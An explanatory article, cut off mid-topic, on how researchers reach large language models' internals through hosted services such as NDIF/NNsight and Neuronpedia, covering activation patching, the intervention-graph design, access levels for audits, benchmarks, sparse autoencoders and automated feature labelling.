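# Researcher access to model internals through hosted interfaces: auditing, reproducibility and risks

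## What is a hosted interface to a model's internals, and why would a researcher need one?

A large language model computes many intermediate values as it turns one piece of text into another. A hosted interface is a service that runs such a model on the operator's machines and lets users read or change these values over the internet. A commercial chatbot also runs on the operator's machines, but its users normally see only the finished text. One hosted interface is the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), which a group at Northeastern University built with money from the US National Science Foundation. Researchers use it through NNsight, a Python library.

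Most people who want the intermediate values work in interpretability, the study of what models learn and why they behave as they do. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe an "interpretability gap" between what models can do and what anyone knows about how they do it. They think the gap matters for safety because behavioural tests can miss a model that behaves well for the wrong reasons.

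### One prompt, from tokens to logits

*NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) uses the prompt "The Louvre is located in the city of" as a worked example for Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model with 8 billion weights. The weights are the numbers the model learned in training, and they stay the same whatever the prompt.

Software first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model then looks up a vector for each token, in this case a list of 4,096 numbers, and passes the vectors through 32 layers. Each layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between positions, so that the vector at "of" can pick up something from "Louvre" several tokens earlier. The second part, a small network called an MLP (multilayer perceptron), works on each position separately. Both parts add their results to the vector they read instead of replacing it.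 Leaving out some rescaling, one layer does this to the vector *h* at a given position:

*h′ = h + attention(h, earlier positions)*, then *h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)*

This running vector is called the residual stream. Its values, and those inside the attention and MLP parts, are activations, numbers that the model computes for this particular prompt.

After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into logits, one raw score for every token it could produce next. The softmax function turns the logits *z* into probabilities, *pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)*. For the Louvre prompt, "Paris" has the highest probability.

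The researcher then runs a second prompt, "The Colosseum is located in the city of", and saves the vector that the sixth layer produces at the last token of "Colosseum". During the Louvre run, she replaces the vector at the last token of "Louvre" with the saved one and lets the remaining layers run. The model outputs "Rome". This shows that the vector at that position contains enough information about the building to determine the answer. A deliberate change like this is called an intervention, and this type is called activation patching. Interventions can be smaller. In another example from Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, setting three values inside a single MLP to 10 makes the model continue "The truth is the" with "lie".

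Trying every layer and every token this way takes hundreds of runs, but gradients can be used to estimate the results faster. Let *L* be the logit for "Paris" minus the logit for "Rome". The gradient *g* of *L* at a point in the residual stream measures how much *L* would change if the vector there changed slightly. One backward pass gives the gradient at every point, and replacing the vector *h_old* with *h_new* then changes *L* by roughly *g · (h_new − h_old)*. The estimate can be poor when the two vectors are far apart, so a careful researcher checks the promising places with real patches.

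Reading a model's activations can show what information they contain, but researchers need to change them to test whether the model uses it. For example, a researcher might train a small classifier, called a probe, to tell from the activations whether a word is a noun or a verb. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain that information, but the model may not use it. *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026), a review of 337 articles on what models know about syntax, makes this point and reports that only 19% of them use interventional methods. An interface that returns activations but accepts no changes would let a researcher train the probe but not test whether the model uses the information it detects.

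### How much of this an outsider can see

The usual terms for degrees of access come from software testing. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) adapted them to AI and added two of its own, "de facto white-box" and "outside-the-box".

| Access | What the outsider gets | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Chooses inputs, sees outputs | Test sets, hand-written attacks |
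| Grey-box | Some internals, such as output probabilities or certain activations | Attacks that follow the probabilities |
| De facto white-box | Runs any process on the model, but cannot copy the weights | Gradient-based attacks, interpretability, fine-tuning (further training) |
| White-box | Everything inside the model, weights included | A copy of the model |
| Outside-the-box | Code, documents, training data, internal test results | Checks on how the developer built and deployed the model |

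A hosted interface can provide anything from grey-box to de facto white-box access, depending on which operations the operator allows. Outside-the-box access, which includes information about training data, is separate from this scale. A researcher can have all of a model's weights on her own disk and know almost nothing about its training data, as is normal with many open-weight models (models whose weights anyone may download).

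Casper and colleagues would call the training procedure and source code outside-the-box access, but *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) counts them as part of white-box access. It also argues that black-box access is the minimum an audit needs, because it gives concrete evidence about the actual system. Casper and colleagues, as their title suggests, think auditors should ask for more than that.

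### Lending the tool and keeping the file

The idea of controlled remote access came from outside interpretability. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, was worried about misuse. He observed that a trained model is both a file and a tool. Anyone who has the file can copy it, retrain it and pass it on. Structured access means that the owner keeps the file and offers the tool through an interface, which lets the owner decide what users can do with it.

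In Shevlane's scheme, the operator needs two sets of controls. Use controls govern who may use the model and for what. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from getting around the first set by retraining the model or building their own version. He thought publishing a model with a piece missing was a poor substitute. For example, Microsoft researchers released DialoGPT, a chatbot whose replies were often offensive, without the last bit of code needed to produce text. Users either got no text or found replacement code online and had a complete chatbot. An operator can also withdraw a hosted model that turns out to be harmful, but can't recall a model file once people have downloaded it.

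Shevlane's proposal leaves room for interpretability research, even though its experiments consist largely of modifying the model. He allowed for modifications that the operator authorises and carries out at arm's length, and he named interpretability tests on private models as a use worth allowing. The Louvre patch is harmless in the relevant sense because it lasts for one run and leaves the weights unchanged.

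In the memo *Creating a Resilient AI Ecosystem with NDIF and NNsight*, Bau (2024), who leads the NDIF project, presents hosted access as a middle ground between open and closed models. The technology could provide this, but NDIF's initial aim was only to serve large open-weight models. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues state that it gives no access to proprietary models like GPT-4 or Claude.

Users can download an open-weight model elsewhere, so a hosted interface that keeps them away from the weights protects almost nothing, and the service it provides is hardware and engineering. The weights of a closed model stay with its developer, so a hosted interface would be the only way for users to reach the model's internals, and guarding the weights would be a large part of its function. Which models are open changes from year to year. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Supporting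 External Safety Research* (2025) listed Meta, DeepSeek and Z.ai as publishing the weights of frontier models, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Alibaba as publishing only those of non-frontier models.

### What researchers asked for

An operator deciding which kinds of access to grant is helped by knowing what researchers would do with them. Bucknall and Trager (2023) studied this in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*. They sorted access into five kinds: sampling outputs, fine-tuning, inspecting internals, modifying internals, and information about the model, such as its training data. They then coded 66 safety papers by the access each had used and interviewed 12 researchers.

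Of the 25 interpretability papers in the sample, 14 studied models that the researchers or their own organisation had built, 9 studied downloadable models, and 2 used a mix of sources. None relied on a commercial interface alone. Papers that tested capabilities or safety from the outside needed much less access, and 5 of those 15 used only a commercial interface. Company researchers had inside access in 26 of their 37 papers, while academics had it in 1 of 18. The sample leans towards industry because the search began with the publications of five AI companies and laboratories and then followed citations. The counts are therefore better evidence of which researchers could do which kinds of work than of the size of each field.

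Seven of the interviewees, all academics, said they often chose projects based on the access they had. One said of interpretability that "at least at our current level of understanding, you'd need everything." They disagreed about whether an interface could provide that. One thought a researcher could map where a model stores a fact without ever seeing the underlying numbers. Another thought any useful interface would reveal a lot about the model's architecture.

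Some of the problems had nothing to do with internals. Bucknall and Trager describe an author who attributed a model's behaviour to its training on human feedback. After publication, several credible sources told the author that the model had never been trained that way, which invalidated the explanation, however good the observations were.

Bucknall and Trager's recommendations are modest. They want developers to build a "research API" that offers information about the model, logits and a choice of sampling methods, stable versions, fine-tuning, and families of related models. Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) repeated the request for stable versions a year later. Bucknall and Trager's core list omits reading and changing activations, which interpretability depends on most, probably because they considered the methods too immature for the largest models.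 They expected the case for such access to grow if the methods improved. NDIF provides this access, though for models whose weights were already public.

### Why not just download the model?

A researcher studying a small open-weight model should download it and run it themselves. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, takes up 16 GB at 2 bytes per weight, which fits on one good graphics processor (GPU).

The largest model in the same family, Llama 3.1 405B, is another matter:

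405 billion weights × 2 bytes = 810 GB

810 GB ÷ 80 GB per GPU = 10.1, so at least 11 GPUs

That figure covers only the weights and assumes the 80 GB GPUs common in research clusters. Activations also need memory, and gradients need more. Storing each weight in half a byte would reduce the total to about 200 GB, but rounding the weights that much changes the activations the researcher wants to study.

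Researchers face an engineering problem as well as the expense. Eleven GPUs usually span more than one machine, so the model is split across machines and the researcher's code has to find the right vector in the right piece. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues say the difficulty jumps at around 70 billion weights, and Bau says that beyond about 100 billion, most academics can't do the work in practice. The operators of a shared service solve the engineering problem once and keep the model loaded for everybody.

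Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues tried to measure whether this held research back. Of the 411 works cited in a 2024 survey of interpretability, they kept the 184 papers from 2019 or later that had experiments on open-weight transformers. For each paper, they noted the largest model studied and its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing earns about 25%. Among the papers since February 2023, 60.6% studied models scoring below 40%, although far better open-weight models had come out by then. The gap in size also grew. The median newly released open-weight model was 2.7 times as large as the median model under study in 2019–2020, and 10.3 times as large in 2024.

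These figures are now out of date, and they have limitations. The papers come from one survey's bibliography, and a few models had no MMLU score, so the team filled in values from models of similar size. Nobody seems to have repeated the count with the same method, and the field has grown a lot since. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) found 100 papers on mechanistic interpretability at three venues in 2025, 3.7 times as many as before.

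The closest thing to a newer count is the syntax review by Graichen and colleagues, which covers work up to July 2025. BERT, a model from 2018, and its variants account for 58% of the review's results. But the review covers one topic and all the years since BERT appeared, so it cannot show which models researchers have chosen to study recently. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, is better evidence of that. Its four baseline models range from GPT-2 Small, with 117 million weights, to Llama 3.1 8B.

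None of those four needs a cluster, which suggests that hardware explains only part of the preference for small models. Researchers also know GPT-2 Small well and can compare a new result with many old ones. Some methods also required too much compute to run on the largest models, regardless of who owned the GPUs, as one of Bucknall and Trager's interviewees said in 2023. A hosted interface removes the hardware obstacle, which is one of several, and is most useful to researchers whose questions only make sense on a very large model.

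### Running an experiment or looking up a result

With NDIF, a researcher sends instructions for her own experiment, and the service carries them out inside the model and returns the values she asked for. Other services, such as the public website Neuronpedia, mainly publish results that somebody has already computed. Much of Neuronpedia's content comes from sparse autoencoders, which are small networks trained to rewrite a model's activations as a few active "features" out of many thousands. A feature often matches a recognisable concept.

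A researcher can check in a minute, without a GPU or code, whether a model has a feature for museums, but only if someone else has already processed that model and layer. Testing whether the Colosseum vector still turns "Paris" into "Rome" when pasted in at layer 20 requires running the model. Some sites offer both lookup and model runs, and Neuronpedia also lets visitors try certain interventions live, so the distinction is more between functions than between organisations.

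## How does a remote experiment on a model's activations run?

On NDIF, an experiment starts as a few lines of Python on the researcher's laptop. The earlier example, which makes Llama 3.1 8B continue "The truth is the" with "lie", is easy to follow because it changes only three numbers.

They sit in the MLP of layer 16 (NNsight counts from zero, so this is the seventeenth of the 32 layers). An MLP expands the residual-stream vector into a longer vector, whose entries researchers call neurons, and then multiplies the result by a matrix that shrinks it back to 4,096 numbers. Just before that last multiplication, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues overwrite neurons 394, 5490 and 8929 with the value 10, at the last token only. If *aᵢ* is what neuron *i* would have held and *wᵢ* is its column in the matrix, the vector that the MLP adds to the residual stream changes by

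*(10 − a₃₉₄) w₃₉₄ + (10 − a₅₄₉₀) w₅₄₉₀ + (10 − a₈₉₂₉) w₈₉₂₉*

The remaining 15 layers then work with the changed vector.

### Writing the experiment down

Researchers usually make such changes with PyTorch, the Python library that runs most open-weight models. PyTorch lets them attach a hook, a function that runs whenever a chosen part of the model runs. With hooks, this edit takes six lines, and the model has to be in the memory of the same machine. With NNsight it takes three, here in slightly condensed form:

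```
with model.trace("The truth is the", remote=True):
    mlp.input[:, -1, [394, 5490, 8929]] = 10
    output = model.output.save()
```

The first line opens a tracing context. In the design that NNsight's developers published in 2024, NNsight recorded each of the two indented lines as an operation to perform later, which programmers call deferred execution. `mlp.input` returned a stand-in for a vector that had not been computed yet, and NNsight also recorded anything the researcher did to the stand-in.

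The laptop doesn't need the model's weights for this. NNsight downloads only the model's configuration from Hugging Face, the website where developers publish open-weight models, and uses it to build an empty model that has every layer but no weights. If the researcher turns on checking, NNsight runs dummy data through the empty model to test whether the shapes fit. This catches many mistakes, such as adding a vector of the wrong length, before she submits the experiment.

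The last line of the example is necessary because the server discards each intermediate value once no remaining operation uses it. Calling `.save()` keeps a value and returns it to the laptop. Setting `remote=True` sends the experiment to NDIF, and without it the same code runs on the researcher's own machine. *The Fabric*, NDIF's overview of the service, therefore suggests developing a method on a small model locally, then running the same code on a large one.

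### The intervention graph

The recorded operations, with the links between them, form the intervention graph. To define it, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues start from the model's own computation, which they treat as a graph too:

*C = (V, A, E)*, with *E ⊆ (V × A) ∪ (A × V)*

*V* contains the variable nodes, which are values, such as the residual-stream vector after layer 16. *A* contains the apply nodes, which are operations, such as the matrix multiplication in an MLP. *E* contains the arrows, each of which runs from a value to an operation that uses it or from an operation to a value it produces. Because values and operations alternate, a researcher can specify exactly where to read or edit by naming the value she wants to read or the operation whose input she wants to replace.

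Each of the other conditions prevents a specific problem. Only one operation may produce a given value, because if two did, the result would depend on which ran last. Any number of operations may use that value. A transformer needs this, since the same residual-stream vector goes into the attention part and also straight to the addition that follows. An operation may take many values but produces only one. This rules nothing out, since an operation with several outputs can bundle them into one value. The graph must be connected, so that every node belongs to the computation at hand. The arrows must not form a loop, because each value in the loop would depend on another value in it and the computation could never start.

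A user's edit is a second, much smaller graph of the same kind, *C′ = (V′, A′, E′)*, plus two sets of arrows that join it to the model:

- Getters, *G ⊆ V × A′*, carry a value from the model to one of the user's operations.
- Setters, *S ⊆ V′ × A*, carry a value from the user's graph to one of the model's operations.

The user's operations need getters to read from the model and setters to change it. Both kinds of arrow run from a value to an operation, so values and operations still alternate when the user's graph joins the model's.

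In the example, a getter passes the neuron vector to an operation that sets three of its entries to 10, and a setter passes the altered vector to the matrix multiplication. A second edit has only a getter, which passes the model's output to the save operation. The intervention graph is the union of all such edits. The developers use the term "interleaving" for the step that joins this graph to the model.

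Two graphs without loops can still form a loop when they are joined. Suppose a researcher reads the output of layer 20 and writes it into layer 10 during the same run. Layer 20 depends on layer 10, which would now depend on layer 20. The final rule prevents such loops. Given a getter from *v* to *a′* and a setter from *v′* to *a*, no path may lead from *a* to *v*, or from *v′* to *a′*. Roughly, an edit cannot read something that its own change will affect. The rule makes sense for one edit at a time, but applying it to all the edits in an experiment at once would forbid the "lie" example, which saves an output that depends on the neurons it has just set.

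The researcher can still copy layer 20's vector into layer 10 by saving it in one run and inserting it in a second. NNsight can send both runs as one "session", which keeps the vector on the server between them. Sessions also allow remote training. In one of the paper's examples, the server creates a small add-on for the last MLP of Llama 3.1 70B, trains it on 100 copies of a blank prompt to produce "Paris", and returns the trained add-on to the laptop. The model's own weights don't change.

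### From the laptop to the GPUs and back

When the tracing context closes, the request goes through these steps in the 2024 design:

1. NNsight serialises the graph, which means that it converts the graph into a form that can travel. The form is JSON, a plain-text format for structured data. NNsight sends it to NDIF's front-end server.
2. The front end puts the graph into an object store, a shared holding area, and adds the request to a queue.
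3. A router passes the request to the machines that hold the right model. For a model as large as Llama 3.1 405B, NDIF cuts the weights into slices, or shards, and puts them on different GPUs. Shard 0 receives the request and forwards the complete graph to all the others, which wait until they have it.
4. The model runs, with hooks on the parts that the graph refers to. When the run reaches the MLP in layer 16, the hook hands the neuron vector to the user's operations, which write the three 10s and hand it back. NNsight removes the hooks at the end.
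5. Shard 0 gathers the saved values, puts them into the front end's object store and notifies the laptop, which downloads them. The variable `output` now holds real numbers, and the rest of the script picks the token with the highest logit and prints it.

Step 4 is harder on a model that spans several GPUs, because neurons 394 and 8929 might be on different ones. NDIF therefore tracks where each piece of the activation vector is, assembles the full vector, applies the user's operations, and splits it again. This adds some traffic between GPUs, but the researcher writes the same line of code for a model with 405 billion weights as for one with 8 billion.

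### Why the experiment travels to the model

NDIF could have sent activations to the laptop and let researchers edit them there. The sizes involved make this a bad idea. Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers, and its residual stream is 16,384 numbers wide. At 2 bytes a number, the residual stream after every layer, for a text of 1,000 tokens, comes to

126 × 16,384 × 1,000 × 2 bytes ≈ 4.1 GB

while one layer at one token comes to

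16,384 × 2 bytes ≈ 33 KB

In one test, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues used a network that carried about 60 MB per second. At that speed, the first transfer takes 69 seconds and the second about half a millisecond. For a dataset of 1,000 such texts, the first transfer would total 4.1 TB. The experiment is a short text file, whereas sending the model to the researcher would mean moving 810 GB of weights, which would take almost four hours.

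Many experiments need even less than one vector in return. In the Louvre experiment, the researcher mostly wants the difference between the logits for "Paris" and "Rome", which the server can compute and send as a single number. The "lie" example downloads a logit for every token in the model's vocabulary at every position in the prompt, but uses only the highest one at the last position. This waste hardly matters for four words, but a researcher who saves everything from a long text will again be transferring gigabytes.

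In an earlier system called Petals, volunteers each host some layers of a large model, and researchers run their interventions on their own computers. Each intervention requires sending the activations to the researcher's computer and back before the next layer can run. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues installed private copies of Petals and NDIF on a server with one GPU and timed both over the 60 MB/s connection. The two were about equally fast at ordinary inference, for which Petals was designed. NDIF was significantly faster at activation patching, because it did the patching and computed the logit difference on the server. The test isolates the time spent moving activations. It doesn't measure how Petals performs when its layers are spread across volunteers' computers, and a faster network would narrow the gap.

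### Sharing one loaded copy

On a conventional research cluster, the scheduler gives each researcher whole machines for a period, and the researcher loads the model. NDIF also runs on a cluster, Delta at the University of Illinois, but it keeps models loaded and accepts jobs that may last only a fraction of a second. Several users' experiments run on the same copy of a model, which is called co-tenancy. If ten people share one copy of Llama 3.1 405B instead of each loading their own, the memory needed for weights falls from 8.1 TB to 810 GB.

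Researchers can share a hosted model only if one person's experiment doesn't affect the next person's. The 2024 design keeps each user's edits separate from the model and discards them after one run. It gives users access only to a copy of the stored weights. Garçon, an internal tool at Anthropic, has no such design and lets researchers attach any code to a remote model. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues consider sharing a model unsafe under those conditions, and each Garçon user has to load a separate copy.

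At the time, NDIF's users shared a model sequentially. Their requests waited in a queue, and the model ran them one after another. The developers planned a parallel version that would combine several users' prompts into one batch and give each user's operations access only to that user's rows, although batching can slightly change the numerical results.

A load test of the queue simulated between 1 and 100 users, each requesting the output of a random layer of Llama 3.1 8B on a prompt of at most 24 tokens. As the number of users increased, the median response time rose roughly linearly and response times varied more. These requests were tiny, but a real queue also contains some long training sessions, which delay everyone behind them.

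### What the benchmarks measured

To compare NDIF with a conventional cluster, the team measured set-up time and run time on the same hardware, a machine with four H100 GPUs. Set-up time is how long the model takes to be ready. Run time is how long activation patching then takes on 32 sentences in which the model has to work out which of two people receives something. Most of the models were from OPT, Meta's family of open-weight models. All times are in seconds.

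| Model | Cluster, set-up | Cluster, run | NDIF, set-up | NDIF, run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 125M | 0.64 | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.54 |
| OPT 1.3B | 1.24 | 0.07 | 0.41 | 0.63 |
| OPT 13B | 5.97 | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.77 |
| OPT 66B | 23.70 | 1.89 | 0.42 | 2.74 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.99 | 0.33 | 0.52 | 1.00 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43.62 | 1.99 | 0.70 | 2.37 |

NDIF's run time was longer than a cluster's at every model size measured, usually by between a third and two-thirds of a second, and by 0.85 seconds for OPT 66B. NDIF saves time only in set-up, because the service has already loaded the model. For someone who wants a single result, set-up and run time together are shorter on NDIF for models with 1.3 billion weights or more. These measurements support a narrower claim than Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues make. On their project page they describe substantial improvements over clusters for large models,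 and in their paper they write that run times improve from about 3 billion weights.

NDIF eventually loses its speed advantage when someone loads a model once and keeps using it. With Llama 3.1 70B, NDIF saves about 43 seconds at the start but loses about 0.38 seconds on each batch, so the cluster takes less total time after roughly 114 batches. With Llama 3.1 8B, this happens after 8 or 9. A systematic search over every layer and token easily exceeds that, though a researcher can put many runs into one session to avoid a separate round trip for each.

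The extra time on NDIF comes from the network and from handling the request, not from NNsight itself. On a local machine, NNsight patched Llama 3.1 8B in 0.34 seconds, and three other interpretability libraries took between 0.33 and 0.35 seconds.

Waiting time is also a poor measure of how much GPU time a researcher ties up. A researcher with her own allocation occupies the GPUs even while she reads her results and plans the next experiment, whereas a shared service can run other people's requests in those gaps. The benchmark covers only loading and running, so it leaves out the days a researcher may wait for a cluster allocation and the time she may spend in NDIF's queue.

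### From a graph to Python code

The three lines of the "lie" example would look much the same in 2026, but NNsight ran them differently by then. NDIF's *nnsight* page for version 0.6.2 of the library describes the new mechanism. When Python reaches the tracing context, NNsight captures the source code of the indented block and skips over it. It then starts the model and runs the captured code alongside it in a separate thread (a strand of the program that can pause by itself). When the code reaches `mlp.input`, the thread pauses until the model gets to that MLP. A hook then delivers the actual vector, the code changes it, and the model continues.

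The researcher's code now handles real numbers instead of stand-ins, so she can use an ordinary `if` to apply a change only when some activation exceeds a threshold. Plain Python could not evaluate that condition before the activation existed. However, her code must access layers in the order the model runs them. Code that asks for layer 5 and then for layer 2 fails because the model has already passed layer 2. For the same reason, she cannot read layer 20 and then write into layer 10, so the ban on loops still applies in practice.

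NDIF's *nnsight* page for version 0.8.4 keeps this approach. It tells users to write ordinary Python in the order things happen, and it shows the same kind of trace running on a laptop or, with `remote=True`, on NDIF. Neither page specifies the request format. Since the code no longer turns into a graph of recorded operations, the request presumably carries the captured Python, serialised, instead of the JSON graph it used to carry. An operator can check a list of known operations more easily than a program, so the safety of sharing would then depend more on how well the operator isolates users' code.

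The other change is support for vLLM, a widely used engine for running language models quickly for many users at once. In their 2024 paper, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues listed vLLM among the systems that give only black-box access. Both later pages include an NNsight wrapper for it, and the example for version 0.6.2 collects the logits at each step while vLLM generates five tokens. Researchers can therefore work on internals with the kind of software companies use to serve models, at least on their own hardware. The pages do not state whether NDIF's own servers use vLLM.

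## What do platforms that serve ready-made interpretability results provide?

The "lie" experiment changed three of the thousands of neurons in one MLP. NDIF runs such experiments, but researchers have to find the right neurons themselves. Neuronpedia gives them a place to start by listing models' internal parts with notes on what each part seems to do. Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, built the site in 2023 as a reference work on the neurons of GPT-2 Small, according to his *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* (2025). By November 2026 the models it listed, all open-weight, ranged from GPT-2 Small to Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

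Most of Neuronpedia's entries are features, which come from sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and similar tools, rather than neurons, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons and spreads each concept over many of them.

### From an activation vector to a list of features

An SAE takes an activation vector *x*, such as the residual stream after some layer, and computes

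*h = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)*, then *x̂ = W_dec h + b_dec*

The first step is the encoder and the second is the decoder. Goodfire, an interpretability company, used this form on the residual stream of a Llama 3 model at layer 19, with ReLU as *σ*. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of *h* is the strength of one feature, and the matching column of *W_dec* is that feature's direction. Training looks for matrices and biases that make the following loss small over a large collection of texts:

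*L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ hᵢ*

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which pushes most entries of *h* to zero, and *λ* sets its weight. The columns of *W_dec* usually have a fixed length. Otherwise, training could reduce the penalty without changing the reconstruction by shrinking *h* and lengthening the columns.

Suppose a model's activation vectors had only three numbers, and take *x* = (3, 2, 1). A toy SAE for this model has four features. To keep the arithmetic short, its encoder and decoder use the same directions, every encoder bias is −0.5, and the decoder bias is zero.

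| Feature | Direction | Direction · *x* | Strength after bias and ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.8, 0.6, 0) | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| B | (0, 0, 1) | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| C | (0.6, −0.8, 0) | 0.2 | 0 |
| D | (0, 0.6, −0.8) | 0.4 | 0 |

Two features are active, and the decoder adds them up:

*x̂* = 3.1 × (0.8, 0.6, 0) + 0.5 × (0, 0, 1) = (2.48, 1.86, 0.5)

*x − x̂* = (0.52, 0.14, 0.5)

The squared length of this error is 0.54, about 4% of the squared length of *x*, which is 14. With *λ* = 0.1, the loss is 0.54 + 0.1 × 3.6 = 0.90.

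The model still uses all of *x*, including the part in the error term, but a catalogue of features has no entry for that part. The list of active features also depends on the biases. If they were −0.3, feature D would also be active, at a strength of 0.1. Training sets the biases, and a larger *λ* generally leaves fewer features active.

Real SAEs are much larger. One that Neuronpedia hosts for layer 16 of Llama 3.1 8B has 32,768 features for a vector of 4,096 numbers.

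### The feature page

Every feature on Neuronpedia has its own page, whose address includes the model, the SAE and an index number. Each page shows the texts on which the feature was most active, how often it is active, the tokens it makes more or less likely, and usually an explanation written by a language model. Neuronpedia's *SAE Features* guide uses feature 650 of an SAE for layer 6 of GPT-2 Small as its example.

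Preparing this requires running a lot of text through the model. For the layer 16 SAE, it took 24,576 passages of 128 tokens each, about 3.1 million tokens, from a public training corpus. The token lists need no text, because multiplying a feature's direction by the matrix that produces the logits shows which tokens the feature directly favours. One layer 16 feature favours "closely", "progress", "trends", "developments" and "monitor", which suggests it relates to following how a situation develops. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) note in *Circuit Tracing*, a paper from Anthropic, that such lists mean more for features in later layers. An early feature can also affect the output indirectly, through the many layers that follow it.

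Stored examples cover only the text someone chose to run, so visitors can also type in their own text and see where the feature activates. On some pages, this is the only way to check a label. For example, one feature that Neuronpedia labels "documentation links and related topics" is active on 0.006% of tokens, and its page has token lists but no example texts.

The site's other functions also combine stored material with fresh computation.

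| Function | Ready beforehand | Run on request |
|---|---|---|
| Feature page | Example texts, token lists, usually an explanation | The feature's activity on new text, further explanations and scores |
| Search by meaning | Explanations of the features | A comparison with the visitor's query |
| Search by inference | The model and its SAEs | The visitor's text, to find the most active features |
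| Steering | Feature directions | Text that the model writes with the change in place |
| Attribution graph (the route from a prompt to one output token) | Networks that stand in for the MLPs, feature labels, some finished graphs | A graph for a new prompt |

A search by meaning compares the query with the features' explanations, so it will miss a museum feature that has a bad explanation. A search by inference can still find that feature, because it runs a sentence about museums through the model and lists the features that become active.

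To steer a model, a visitor picks a feature and a strength *α*, and Neuronpedia adds *α* times the feature's direction to the activations while the model writes. Visitors can also upload their own direction. An example from Neuronpedia's Python library adds a "dinosaurs" vector at layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, with strength 44. When asked for a one-sentence story, the model starts with "The last dinosaur roared". According to Neuronpedia's *Privacy Policy & Terms of Use* (2025), the site stores the results of steering and of searches by inference, so that reopening a link doesn't use the GPU again. It doesn't store one-time tests of a feature, which take little compute to repeat.

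In *Natural Language Autoencoders*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and Ong (2026) present a newer tool that turns an activation directly into a written description, without a fixed list of features. Neuronpedia runs it on request for one layer each of a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. As Huang, Yeh and colleagues (2026) explain in *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity*, the training objective is again reconstruction, so the text has to carry enough information for a second step to recover the activation.

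### How a language model labels a feature

No team could label tens of millions of features by hand. The research group EleutherAI estimated that automatically labelling 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost $1,300 in fees with Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods. It found the open models' explanations reasonably good, though somewhat worse than Claude's.

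A typical method shows a language model some of the texts on which a feature is most active and asks what they have in common. In *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* (2025), Lin describes a feature in Gemma 2 2B that this method failed on. Given the feature's most active tokens, Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered "citation numbers". But the token after each of them was "8", and the feature apparently helps Gemma predict that digit.

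Lin's replacement method gives the explaining model more information. According to Neuronpedia's *np_max-act-logits* page, it shows the model 24 tokens around each peak of activity with the peak token marked, the tokens that come right after the peaks, and the ten tokens whose logits the feature raises most. For the feature above, the new label is "say 8". Lin expects the method to do worse on subtle patterns that span long passages, since it relies mostly on short lists of tokens.

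The label also depends on which model writes it. For one feature in the first layer of Gemma 2 2B, Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote "con" and GPT-4.1 nano wrote "science/tech". Both labels fit the phrase "study population was non-consecutively included" in the displayed passage. But each would lead a visitor to expect the feature to activate on very different text, and a visitor who sees only one label has no reason to suspect the other.

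The explaining model may also need instructions that suit the subject. In *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (2026), Lin, Chanin and Hanna report that the usual methods gave a model trained only on Python labels like "snippets of code", which describe all of its training data. An explainer written for Python gave more specific labels, like "for loop and its iterable".

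### How another model scores the label

Neuronpedia offers several scoring methods, and Neuronpedia's *eleuther_fuzz* page describes one from EleutherAI. A language model reads the explanation and then a series of passages with some tokens highlighted. For each passage it has to decide whether the feature is active on those tokens. The test uses 100 passages where the feature is active, ten from each tenth of its range of strength, and 100 where it isn't. The score is

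*score = ½ (TP/P + TN/N)*

*P* is the number of active passages, and *TP* is how many of them the model recognised. *N* is the number of inactive passages, and *TN* is how many of them it correctly rejected. If the model recognises 85 of 100 active passages and rejects 60 of 100 inactive ones, the score is (0.85 + 0.60)/2 = 0.725. An explanation so vague that it fits everything gets (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5, the same as guessing. Sampling active passages across the range of activation strength also lowers the score of an explanation that fits only the strongest examples, because the model misses the weaker ones.

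A high score is still weaker evidence than it looks, because the feature being tested is active in half the test passages. In ordinary text, the documentation feature is active on only 60 tokens per million. Suppose its label scored 0.9, with 90% of both active and inactive cases classified correctly. If those error rates held for ordinary text, predicting the feature from its label would produce 54 correct hits and about 100,000 false alarms per million tokens.

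Ameisen and colleagues found a second problem when they studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds. They had labeled features by reading example texts, and found numerous mistakes when they checked features on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. For instance, they had labeled one feature as representing sums that end in 5, but it represented adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. The wrong label would probably do well on the score above, because every such sum ends in 5 and few random passages contain a sum. To catch the error, the test would need examples like 7 + 8, which ends in 5 but doesn't add a 6 and a 9, and somebody would have to think of them. Ameisen and colleagues note that nobody can list every case for something like refusal.

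### A different SAE gives different features

Feature 650 is defined by one SAE rather than by GPT-2 Small itself. Neuronpedia hosts at least three SAEs for the residual stream around layer 6 of that model, each from a different group and with its own list of features.

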